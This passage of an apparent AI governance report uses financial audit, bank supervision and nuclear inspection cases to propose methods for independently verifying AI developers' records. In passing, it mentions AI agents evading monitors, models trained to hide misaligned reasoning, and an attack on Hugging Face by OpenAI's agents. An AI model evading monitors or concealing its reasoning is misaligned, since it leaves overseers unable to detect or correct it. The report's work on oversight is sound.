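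The full numbers would have exposed the trick. The auditors chose 2,000 lines to confirm with the borrowers. If the repeats were spread evenly, the sample contained roughly 60 pairs of lines that each referred to a single loan. But someone involved in the fraud got hold of the sample and used the computer to find the duplicates. Staff then addressed the confirmation letters for those duplicates to colleagues or friends, who replied as instructed. When the auditors asked for the papers behind the same loan twice, staff produced the file of another loan with the same balance and last three digits, or forged one.

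When an auditor picked a fake insurance policy to check, staff forged the policy, the application and the medical report, or supplied papers from a real policy that had ended. Fred Levin, the company's second-in-command, did not let auditors write to policyholders, saying it would "upset the salesmen". Auditors rarely did so anyway, because a policy is a promise to pay and companies seldom exaggerate what they owe.

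The company also falsely claimed to own about $24 million of bonds. It rented an office in Chicago under a name very close to that of a real bank, and prepared a letter to that address asking the bank to confirm the bonds. An Equity Funding officer went to Chicago to wait for the letter, and apparently signed it and sent it back. The auditors had posted the letter and received the reply themselves, but they had let the client choose the address.

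One accounting firm, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, came closer to uncovering the fraud at Equity Funding. It worked for the parent company of a reinsurer, whose president wanted to make sure that the policyholders were real people. Early in 1971 it found problems, such as missing files, with more than 20% of the policies it sampled. It sent 66 letters to the salesmen about the doubtful policies, and 49 came back with a confirmation. One participant in the fraud had the impression that head office had told the branches to confirm whatever the accountants asked about. On the accountants' next visit, Equity Funding's officials said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left and never came back.

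The AICPA committee concluded that ordinary audit procedures, properly applied, would probably have detected the fraud. The AICPA, as an accountants' association, had an interest in finding its own standards adequate, but other evidence supports the conclusion. When Grosman's team took over, the ledger showed about $108 million of customer loans, while the detailed computer file added up to $43 million. An auditor who had produced a list directly from that file and compared its total with the ledger would have seen the difference. The committee accepted that some of the deception would have been much harder to catch, such as $21.8 million owed by two foreign companies. Equity Funding secretly controlled both companies, so an auditor's request to confirm the debts would have gone to the client itself.

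The auditors were also close to the company. The man who led the parent company's audit had his own office on its executive floor and had only just passed the examinations for certified accountants. An official involved in the later inquiries told Robertson that auditors who raised questions got nonsensical answers and did not pursue the matter. In 1975 a jury convicted three of the accountants.

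### How the fraud came out

In March 1973, Ronald Secrist, a former officer whom Equity Funding had dismissed, told New York's insurance regulator and Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, about the company's fraud. The regulator passed the information to California and Illinois. Two Illinois examiners arrived without notice on 12 March and pretended the visit was routine, because officials feared that the company would destroy records. Equity Funding tapped the examiners' telephone calls, according to *Brief for the Securities and Exchange Commission* by Goelzer, Gonson and colleagues.

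By 30 March the examiners had spent 18 days at the company without finding a single fake policy, according to what the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, told senators later that year (Garrett (1973), in *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*). Earlier interviews had also failed to uncover the fraud. In 1971 the SEC had heard that the company might be overstating its assets and had questioned current and former staff, but at least one of them withheld what he knew.

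The examiners obtained hard evidence when they went to the real bank in Chicago and found that it had never held the bonds. At about the same time, auditors telephoned people listed as policyholders in suspicious groups of policies. Only six of the 35 they reached confirmed that they had the policy. The company filed for bankruptcy on 5 April. A grand jury later indicted 22 people, all of whom pleaded guilty to at least one charge or were convicted at trial (Supreme Court, *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, 1983).

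Anyone could have spotted one discrepancy years earlier. Equity Funding reported selling $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, mostly policies of the Pennsylvania Life Insurance Company, but that insurer had published a figure of only $58.6 million for the policies Equity Funding sold. Robertson found no sign that any auditor or regulator had compared the two figures. Fabio Giglietto later caught Facebook's error with the same kind of comparison.

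### Madoff's trading records

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, reported steady profits for decades from share and option trades he never made, and paid withdrawals with other clients' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion. His staff looked up past market prices and chose trades that would have produced the returns he wanted, so a client who checked a statement against the prices in newspapers found nothing wrong.

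When outside accountants or examiners visited, the staff generated matching order records and ledgers by computer. They also forged reports from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central record of who holds most American shares. The firm's own auditor, David Friehling, ran a tiny practice and later admitted that he had not done real audits.

The SEC examined or investigated Madoff's business several times without confirming the trades with an outsider. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that in May 2006 Madoff gave investigators his firm's account number at the depository and expected them to discover the fraud. They never obtained the account's records, which would have shown less than $24 million of large-company shares. The statements of just a few client funds showed more than $2.5 billion.

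### What a sample can reveal

In both frauds, the examiners picked items from a list that the company had made and then accepted the company's papers for those items. Choosing the items at random did not help, and a larger sample would have produced more forged papers. A small sample would have been enough if the examiners had got their evidence from outside the company. If two-thirds of the policies on a list are fake, a random sample of five will include at least one fake in 242 cases out of 243. The auditor then has to reach the five policyholders without the company's help.

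A sample drawn from a company's list cannot reveal what the list leaves out. Auditors look for invented entries by checking the list against outside evidence, but to find omissions they start from an outside record and check that each item in it appears on the list. The AICPA committee warned that writing to policyholders would not uncover policies that the company had failed to record.

Equity Funding and Madoff invented entries to look richer. An AI developer that wanted to look safer would have more reason to omit entries, such as transcripts in which an agent misbehaved. AI reviewers therefore need to start from an outside record more than financial auditors do, roughly as METR and Redwood did when they traced message-board posts back to OpenAI's transcripts.

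### The American rules on evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is detailed enough, a requirement that the loan list without names or full numbers would have failed.

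Auditors can save a great deal of work at a well-run company by testing its controls instead of its data. This is riskier when senior managers are dishonest, because they can often override the controls. Equity Funding let people from outside its data-processing department use the computers and change files, so an auditor who tested its controls should have concluded that the records were unreliable.

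*AS 1105* also treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company or when the auditor obtains it directly. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about a control. More evidence of the same poor quality does not make up for its weakness, so reading more of Madoff's records would not have been enough for his examiners.

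The PCAOB's *AS 2310* covers confirmations, the written replies that auditors request from banks, customers and other outsiders. It applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*, the auditor must select the items, send the requests and receive the replies. The official notice at Justia (2023) says auditors can also get evidence by looking directly at records that an outside source maintains. They may no longer rely solely on requests that ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees.

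Grosman's experience shows why silence is poor evidence. After the fraud, his team wrote to everyone listed as an Equity Funding policyholder. Many people with valid policies never answered, even though the scandal was in the news and their insurance was at stake. An auditor would have accepted fake policies by treating silence as agreement, or rejected real ones by treating it as proof of fraud.

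Paragraph .10A, a newer part of *AS 1105*, covers electronic information that the company received from an outside source and gave to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. Madoff's forged depository reports are an extreme example of the risk of getting outside evidence through the client.

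The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies the first audits under it cover 2026. Audit firms found it hard to interpret. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents them, complained that oral discussions with the PCAOB's staff were "not enough" and asked for published guidance or amendments (CAQ 2025). In September 2025 the PCAOB (2025) issued a policy statement on applying the paragraph, and its staff followed with worked examples on 1 October. Since auditors needed this much help with records such as purchase orders, AI reviewers will probably need detailed examples for transcripts and training logs.

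An AI reviewer could adapt most of these rules:

| Audit rule | What an AI reviewer would do |
|---|---|
| Test whether the company's information is accurate and complete | Pick agent runs from a separate record, such as computing bills or network logs, and look for them among the supplied transcripts |
| Or test the controls over that information | Find out who can edit or delete logs, then have a test entry removed and see whether the system records the deletion |
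| Check that the information is detailed enough | Refuse extracts that lack full run numbers, times or model versions |
| Prefer evidence obtained directly | Run the database search personally, or at least watch all of it, before accepting the file |
| Control the confirmation requests | Choose which customers, suppliers or affected companies to ask, find their addresses independently, and receive the replies directly |
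| Trace electronic information that came from outside | Ask the cloud company for its own copy of any bill or incident notice the developer supplies |
| Never rely on staff's answers alone | Look for a record that supports what an engineer said |

Most private evaluators could not do all of this under their current agreements. To run the search, they would need the direct database access that METR and Redwood lacked at OpenAI. Writing to customers could breach a confidentiality agreement. A regulator could insist on doing both, but would need staff who knew the systems well enough to write the search.

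### Facts that no outsider can confirm

Financial audits work partly because most transactions leave evidence with someone outside the company, such as a borrower or a bank. Outsiders also hold evidence of some facts about AI models. A cloud provider knows how much computing it sold, a customer keeps the replies it received, and Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack by OpenAI's agents.

These outsiders are useful only if they are independent. Equity Funding owned a bank in the Bahamas that apparently supplied a false notice for $2 million of securities, and the AICPA committee considered a confirmation from that bank inadequate. A cloud company that owns a large share of an AI developer is more independent than a subsidiary, but it would still lose money if the developer's reputation suffered. Outsiders may also respond slowly or refuse to help. Banks took months to answer Grosman's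 team, and others stayed silent because they feared lawsuits. Grosman could have asked a regulator for subpoenas but thought they would take too long.

Examiners cannot check some of the most important facts about an AI model with anyone outside the developer. These facts include the matters on which OpenAI gave METR unverified assurances in 2025, such as whether training had taught a model to hide misaligned reasoning, and anything worrying that an engineer saw but never recorded.

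A reviewer with access to the company can look for indirect evidence. The training code and reward records may show what the developer rewarded, and engineers interviewed separately may contradict one another. The reviewer can also compare totals, as an auditor compares a ledger with the accounts behind it. If a cloud company billed a developer for 100 million hours of processor time, and the training runs and tests on the developer's list account for only 80 million, the other 20 million need an explanation. The comparison can't show what happened in those hours, and it is much harder to make if the developer owns its data centres, because there is no outside bill to check against.

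None of these methods would reveal a conversation that left no record. The AICPA committee reached a similar conclusion about hidden debts, which an auditor could rule out only by writing to every possible creditor. A reviewer who has only the developer's word for a fact should attribute it to the developer in the report and explain which conclusions depend on it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

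Equity Funding's chairman had resisted pressure from Wall Street for years to replace his small audit firm with a better-known one, and the firm had good reason to keep him satisfied. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when companies lose that control over their auditors.

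Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. Over two years, researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 233 of 473 plants, selected at random, while the other 240 kept the existing one. The 233 plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of these auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

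Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully on the treatment plants, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

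Pollution from plants in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings vary), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The average effect is modest, but it shows that honest reports changed what the plants did, presumably because managers expected the regulator to act on them.

The trial is strong evidence for the package as a whole but can't show which part of it worked. Repeat measurements might have been enough, since an auditor who expects a second reading has reason to fear being caught. Central payment might have produced most of the effect by removing the fear of losing a client. The fixed fee was also meant to cover the cost of a proper audit, and the market price often didn't, so some auditors may have taken real measurements because they could now afford to. The accuracy bonus started later than the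 rest, so results from before and after it can be compared, but other things could have changed between the two years.

To separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurement, the researchers would have needed eight groups, one for each combination. With 473 plants, each group would have had about 59, probably too few to detect moderate differences. Testing the package was a sensible way to find out whether reform could work at all, but the results are less useful to a government that can afford only one of the measures.

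AI developers currently have much the same control over reviewers as Gujarat's plants had over their auditors, and the Illinois audit law will not end that control. Brundage and colleagues say other ways of paying for AI audits should be explored urgently. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors. The Gujarat results support the general direction of these proposals, although nobody has tested them on AI.

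Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had many firms that could take the same standard measurements. Only a handful of groups can test a frontier model for deception, and a specialist in biological risks could not easily replace them. A regulator could choose at random from a short list of qualified reviewers for each kind of test. A developer would soon know the two or three names on each list, but it could no longer punish a harsh report by inviting a different reviewer.

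Central payment might help less with nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which worried about future access even when it took no fee. A commercial auditor with several AI clients would be more like the firms in Gujarat.

Repeat measurements seem the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same saved checkpoint, with the same tools and budget. Model outputs vary from run to run, so the teams would need to agree beforehand on how large a difference counts as a discrepancy. The developer would have to keep the checkpoint available for longer and supply more computing power.

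The Gujarat trial mainly concerned auditors' willingness to report what they found. Those auditors could put their own instruments in a chimney, but a reviewer who works from a developer's extracts may be willing to report the truth and still not see it. Peat, Marwick was in that position at Equity Funding. It answered to the reinsurer's parent company and looked harder than the auditors Equity Funding had hired, but had to give up when Equity Funding stopped helping.

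## Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Resident examiners are employees of a regulator who work inside a bank all year. Their counterparts in nuclear power plants are called resident inspectors. They read the firm's internal reports, attend its meetings and question its staff. Peat, Marwick's accountants left Equity Funding when its staff said they were too busy to help, but a company cannot get rid of a resident examiner that way. Charnock and colleagues cite both industries as precedents for a continuous presence at AI companies.

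An examiner who is on site every day learns what normal operation looks like, whom to ask, and when an answer differs from last month's. But daily contact can also weaken an examiner's judgement. Examiners have to get on with the firm's staff, and may soften a finding to avoid conflict. They also come to rely on the firm's reports, and a report that leaves something out will mislead even an examiner who resists social pressure. Social pressure and dependence on the firm's records need different remedies, and the failures at American banks involved both.

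### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises the biggest Wall Street banks for the US central bank. In 1997 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, advised it to monitor banks continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year. Beim (2014) told the Senate that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, called him again in the late spring of 2009 to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming.

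*Inside the New York Fed* (Bernstein and Geier, 2014) reports that Beim could question anyone about anything, on condition that the results stayed secret. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that managers watered down findings through layers of review until everyone could agree. Some staff thought supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused.

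Beim attributed some of the deference to examiners' natural wish to stay on good terms with people they saw every day. The New York Fed typically moved examiners every few years to keep this from turning into regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve or share the outlook of those it oversees. But moving examiners every few years does little against capture that sets in within three weeks, and it doesn't stop managers at headquarters from diluting what examiners write. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up, and rating staff on their "willingness to contradict me". His report became public in 2011, when a commission that Congress had set up to investigate the crisis released it.

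The New York Fed then began to station specialists inside the largest banks. One of them, Carmen Segarra, was a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, the work of making sure a bank follows the rules. She joined the team at Goldman Sachs on 31 October 2011. The team's head, Michael Silva, had helped Beim with his study but had never been an examiner. Segarra used a small recorder to tape about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the New York Fed dismissed her, seven months after she joined.

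Some of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and Banco Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to meet new capital requirements. Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million. Goldman told the examiners about the deal on a Friday afternoon and closed it that Sunday. Silva called it "legal but shady", but the general counsel of the New York Fed warned him against claiming powers it did not have.

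Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive said the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners did not press the point. One of them later worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future. Goldman was legally obliged to answer the New York Fed's questions, so the examiners did not depend entirely on what it volunteered. The worry still had some basis, because the team might never have asked about the deal if Goldman had not mentioned it. METR, which has no legal power to compel answers, had better reason to worry about its relations with OpenAI.

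The dispute before Segarra's dismissal was over whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Early on, she had asked for every division's policy as of 1 November 2011. According to the documents, which arrived months later after a second request, two divisions had adopted their first policy only in December 2011. A Goldman executive had told examiners that there was no single policy. Segarra and another examiner who was present said that in April 2012 compliance specialists posted at other banks agreed with her that Goldman fell short of the Fed's guidance.

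In May a colleague on the Goldman team pointed out that the bank's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva then spent much of a 40-minute meeting urging Segarra to drop her conclusion that Goldman had no policy. He suggested she write that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and needed to improve them dramatically. Segarra replied that the code did not meet the guidance. She offered to go through her evidence with anyone, and said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. Silva dismissed her a week later.

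The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra entirely for her performance. The New York Fed (2014) "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. Some colleagues had found her abrasive, and on the recordings she sometimes interrupts people, including her superiors.

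The recordings are good evidence of what was said, but they do not establish why the New York Fed dismissed Segarra. Silva's wording was a defensible description of a bank with scattered rules and no overall framework, but two compliance experts who read Goldman's code for the journalists agreed with Segarra that it would not satisfy the guidance. The main concern for independence is that her manager wanted the conclusion changed before she submitted it. If she had filed it and a superior had overruled her in writing, both views would have been on record.

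Segarra sued under a 1989 law that protects bank examiners, and a federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014. According to Truthout's *Judge Tosses Retaliation Lawsuit by Fired NY Fed Examiner*, the judge ruled that the law protects an examiner who reveals confidential material to an outsider, but not one whose superiors ask her to change it. The Second Circuit appeals court agreed in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015) that she had failed to state a valid claim. It also held that the three officials she had sued were not linked closely enough to the federal deposit insurer to be liable, according to FindLaw's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015). Neither court decided whether the New York Fed had retaliated against her. The rulings show that a law against outside interference may not protect an examiner from her own managers.

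### The London Whale

The examiners at JPMorgan Chase had difficulty mainly because the bank's reports were incomplete. The bank's Chief Investment Office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. One of its portfolios earned about $2.5 billion between 2007 and 2011. The portfolio's nominal size grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The press called the trader responsible the "London Whale". By the end of 2012 the office had lost more than $6 billion, though the bank as a whole made a profit.

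The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes their work. The bank had not alerted the OCC to the nature and growth of the portfolio behind the trades. Its routine reports combined that portfolio with others, and early in 2012 the OCC stopped receiving some monthly reports on the bank's investment office. The examiners did not notice the missing reports until newspapers wrote about the trades in April.

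The examiners had received other warnings. The investment office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank's regular reports disclosed some of these breaches. The bank also told the OCC about a new risk model that cut the office's measured risk by about half. The examiners investigated neither the breaches nor the new model. When they asked about the portfolio in April, they at first accepted the bank's reassurances.

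Social pressure also played some part. In 2010 OCC examiners told the investment office to document its decisions better. Its head, Ina Drew, complained angrily and at length that they were interfering with the business. The OCC still issued the requirement but failed to make sure the office complied. Examiners may have been timid, or they may have seen little urgency in a unit that was making money. The missing monthly reports are easier to explain, because noticing them required no courage. A checklist of the documents due each month would have been enough.

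The New York Fed, which supervised JPMorgan's parent company, spotted the risk. *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, describes three proposed reviews that never took place. In July 2008 the New York Fed's team planned a review of the office's trading. In August 2009 a visiting Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination, and in September 2010 the resident team planned a narrower one. The New York Fed never told the OCC why it had thought these reviews necessary.

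The inspector general attributed this mainly to competing demands after the financial crisis, too few specialists and poor planning. JPMorgan was in better health than its rivals, so the team found it hard to argue for more staff. The New York Fed and the OCC also had a poor relationship, and the OCC once turned away New York Fed examiners who tried to join its examination of the investment office. New York Fed staff still believed the OCC was covering the risks, but the OCC had concentrated on a different portfolio.

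The inspector general thought the New York Fed had also relied too much on a review by JPMorgan's internal auditors. They had finished the review in the first half of 2009, shortly before the visiting team called for a full examination. Internal auditors can know a bank very well, but they work for the managers whose judgement the examiner is supposed to test. The published report blacks out what appears to be the auditors' rating, so outsiders cannot tell how reassuring it was.

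In the summer of 2011, the New York Fed also replaced all but two members of its JPMorgan team. Neither of the two had worked on the investment office's governance or market risk, so the New York Fed lost much of its knowledge of the office. Months later, the office's portfolio tripled in size. The new team and its superiors learned from newspapers how large the trades were. The inspector general could not say whether any of the planned examinations would have uncovered the weaknesses behind the losses.

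The same reorganisation brought Segarra to Goldman. The change of staff was meant to make supervision more probing, but it left the JPMorgan team more dependent on the bank, because examiners who didn't know where the risks lay had to start with what the bank gave them.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more detailed rules for keeping its resident inspectors independent. It began posting inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has long stationed at least two at each site, so that no inspector has to rely only on their own judgement.

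Federal regulations require the operator to give inspectors office space for their exclusive use and the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, subject to security and radiation rules. The operator may not announce an inspector's arrival to staff unless the inspector asks, which makes it harder for staff to prepare for the visit. An inspector can walk into the control room at night, or compare a pump with its maintenance records.

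The NRC has limited each posting to seven years. Its employees may not own shares in the companies it regulates, and residents are expected to limit their social contact with plant staff, which can be awkward in a small town where the plant is the main employer. Managers from the regional office visit to observe the residents' work and check their objectivity. Residents also inspect other plants, and specialists from outside the site do many of the engineering, radiation and security inspections. Operators cover most of the NRC's budget through fees, but the agency hires, pays and assigns the inspectors.

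### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

These rules did not prevent a serious failure at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor vessel's lid found a large cavity in it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, kept the coolant in.

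The leak had left traces for years. Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of radiation monitors, so workers had to replace the filters far more often than usual. Boric acid also built up on air coolers and on the lid. The Government Accountability Office (2004), Congress's audit agency, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* that the resident inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not recognise that they could point to a significant problem, and so did not fully pass on what they had seen. Many engineers at the time believed that dry boric acid on a hot lid would do little damage.

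The resident inspectors could see evidence that did not depend on the operator's honesty, but they lacked the expertise to interpret it and probably accepted the plant's routine explanations. An inspector who has watched workers change a filter every few days for a year may stop finding it strange. Familiarity can dull an inspector's judgement in this way even if the inspector has not befriended the staff or accepted favours from them.

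The NRC's headquarters relied more directly on the operator. In 2001, after similar cracks appeared at other plants, it asked operators about their inspections of reactor lids. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, misled the agency about how thorough its inspections had been. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, and paid $28 million to settle the criminal case. The residents could not easily have checked the lid themselves, because it is accessible only when the reactor is shut down for refuelling.

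NRC staff had wanted high-risk plants to inspect their reactor lids by the end of 2001 and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, but then let it run until 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy largely drove this decision, though the NRC's chairman disputed that. If the inspector general was right, this concern influenced officials who did not live near the plant and would not have met its workers every day.

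Afterwards the NRC trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and required operators to examine reactor lids regularly. It revised its inspection procedures to follow up problems that operators had long left unresolved, and began monitoring resident inspector vacancies more closely. The agency kept its resident inspectors, and most of its changes aimed to help them understand what they saw.

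### Rotation, familiarity and later jobs

Quantitative research suggests that closeness makes examiners more lenient, though not always for selfish reasons. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting. The law largely fixes the timetable, so a bank cannot choose who comes next, and both sets of examiners use the same rating scale. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often, and banks in states with more lenient regulators were more likely to fail.

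The study found no support for the simplest theory of capture, that state examiners were hoping for jobs in the banks. State regulators seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and differences in resources explained a little of the gap. A state examiner may sincerely think that a harsh rating will lead to job losses in the area. Because the study compares agencies, it cannot show how one examiner's judgement changes over years at one bank.

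*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) comes closer to that question, with an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. This wasn't an experiment, and some factories may have improved between visits. But the results suggest that general expertise helps an auditor while familiarity with one site can hurt, so a regulator might do well to keep its experts and rotate them among sites.

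Expecting a successor can also make people report more honestly. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini's *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010) examines a bank in Argentina that routinely moved loan officers to new borrowers after about three years. As the move approached, officers' reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. If an officer had hidden a problem, the next one would soon have exposed it. Loan officers are not regulators, but a resident examiner who expects to be replaced next year has a similar reason to record awkward facts.

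The evidence on whether the prospect of private-sector jobs makes officials lenient is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted roughly 15% more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of the leniency extended to other prospective employers, and the patents were of lower quality. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases on misleading accounts. It found that lawyers who later joined private law firms generally pursued cases more aggressively, though some subgroups, such as lawyers based in Washington, showed signs of leniency.

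The difference may lie in what the next employer can observe. A law firm wants someone who wins difficult cases, and trials are public. A company applying for patents benefits directly from a generous examiner. Resident examiners in banks do most of their work in confidence, so the public has few ways to tell which incentive is stronger. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more banking regulators moved to private jobs when enforcement was intense. This fits better with banks paying for knowledge of complicated rules than with banks rewarding leniency, but it doesn't rule out favours in individual cases.

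Cooling-off periods are meant to weaken this incentive. Since 2004, American law has barred senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the job, from working for a bank they recently examined. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) studied restrictions on later work that apply to federal employees above a certain salary. In the agencies most exposed to industry, an estimated 32% of regulators kept their pay below the threshold to avoid the restrictions, giving up about 5% of what they could have earned. Regulators who value the option of an industry job that much might also let it influence their work. But a long ban would probably put off some of the specialists an agency most needs.

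Rotating examiners also means losing knowledge of the firm, and when the New York Fed rotated its teams at JPMorgan, most of that loss came at once. Gradual rotation does less damage. If a team of six replaces two members each year, each member serves three years, and four of the six always have at least a year's experience at the firm. The two newcomers can question assumptions while the others still remember which examinations never took place. Outgoing examiners also need to leave searchable notes, since the inspector general found that the JPMorgan teams had depended too heavily on a few key people.

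### Differences for AI examiners

Embedded assessors at AI companies lack the legal authority of bank examiners or nuclear inspectors. An operator that shut out the NRC's resident inspectors would put its licence at risk, whereas OpenAI's assessors work within a scope the company has agreed to. A regulator with resident staff at an AI developer would need the legal right to enter the premises, see records and question employees. It would also need managers willing to use those powers, because the examiners stationed at Goldman could demand information but still worried about seeming too critical.

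Public employment makes rotation easier because the NRC can move an inspector between plants without the inspector losing a salary, while METR and Apollo have few other frontier developers to move their staff to. It also prevents a plant from punishing a harsh report by hiring a different agency, but it gives the agency's own managers power over the examiner. An AI regulator could limit that power by letting examiners file findings before anyone edits them, and by protecting examiners by law when a superior asks them to change a finding.

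Nuclear inspectors also have settled standards for judging a plant. The operating licence at Davis-Besse allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, so the operator could not have argued that a proven nozzle leak was small enough to ignore. Bank examiners have guidance that leaves more room for argument, as Segarra and Silva found. AI assessors have hardly any agreed limits on, for example, how often an internal agent may evade its monitor before the company must stop using it. Without such a limit, a new assessor would have to learn from the developer's staff what counts as normal, and any assessor who objected would have no rule to cite.

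## Checking equipment and models that the inspected party supplies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to verify that governments do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. It must allow for the possibility that a plant's operator is trying to deceive it with the state's help. It still sometimes relies on measuring instruments that the operator runs or shares, and it has had decades to work out when to trust their readings. AI reviewers face a similar problem when a model runs on the developer's servers.

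### How the IAEA authenticates shared instruments

Tolk and Zendel (2009) write in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* that sharing equipment saves money, exposes inspectors to less radiation, and may give the IAEA data it could not get with its own instruments. But they warn that an operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or who can see its data, is better placed to mislead the agency. Without proper authentication, they write, "I don't know" is the only valid answer to the frequent question of whether anyone has ever tampered with the IAEA's data.

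Seals are the simplest protection. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes passive seals, which carry a unique number and markings, and active seals, which monitor a wire or fibre loop electronically and log every opening. A seal leaves evidence that somebody opened the enclosure around a sensor and its cables, but it does not keep anyone out. Seals also inconvenience the operator, which cannot repair a sealed instrument unless an inspector is present. The IAEA must approve and install any software update.

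Signing the data protects a reading after it leaves the enclosure. The instrument uses a secret key to compute a short code from each reading, and an altered reading no longer matches its code. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, advise signing the data as close to the sensor as possible, because signed data can then travel through unprotected cables. In at least one installation, signed data cross the host country's network and are stored on its computers, so the IAEA uses the inspected party's infrastructure without having to trust it. This works only if the agency controls where the signing happens. In one badly planned system, long unprotected cables ran from the sensors to the electronics, and the plant later had to install several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit.

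A signature on a reading does not show that the reading was correct. *Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments* (Hatcher, Hsue and Russo, 1982) describes two ways to check an instrument that the operator controls. In the first, the instrument measures a reference source that the agency has kept under its own protection and whose contents it knows. A correct result shows that the instrument can measure accurately, but the inspector still needs evidence from seals, visual inspection or replacement of key components that it measures the plant's material in the same way.

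The second method does not require the inspector to understand the instrument. The operator uses it to measure a batch of samples, and the inspector secures a copy of the results before choosing which samples to check. The inspector then picks some at random and measures them again, either with portable equipment under IAEA control or at the agency's Safeguards Analytical Laboratory. If the operator's readings are about 2% low on these samples, the same is probably true of the whole batch. Hatcher and colleagues caution that an odd result more often comes from a broken instrument or a mistake than from tampering, so inspectors should rule out the first two before suspecting tampering.

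Shipping highly radioactive samples is slow and expensive. The IAEA's guide to designing reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, therefore suggests that the operator provide space on site for a laboratory that the agency staffs and controls. The plant at Rokkasho in Japan has an on-site laboratory that the IAEA runs jointly with a Japanese authority.

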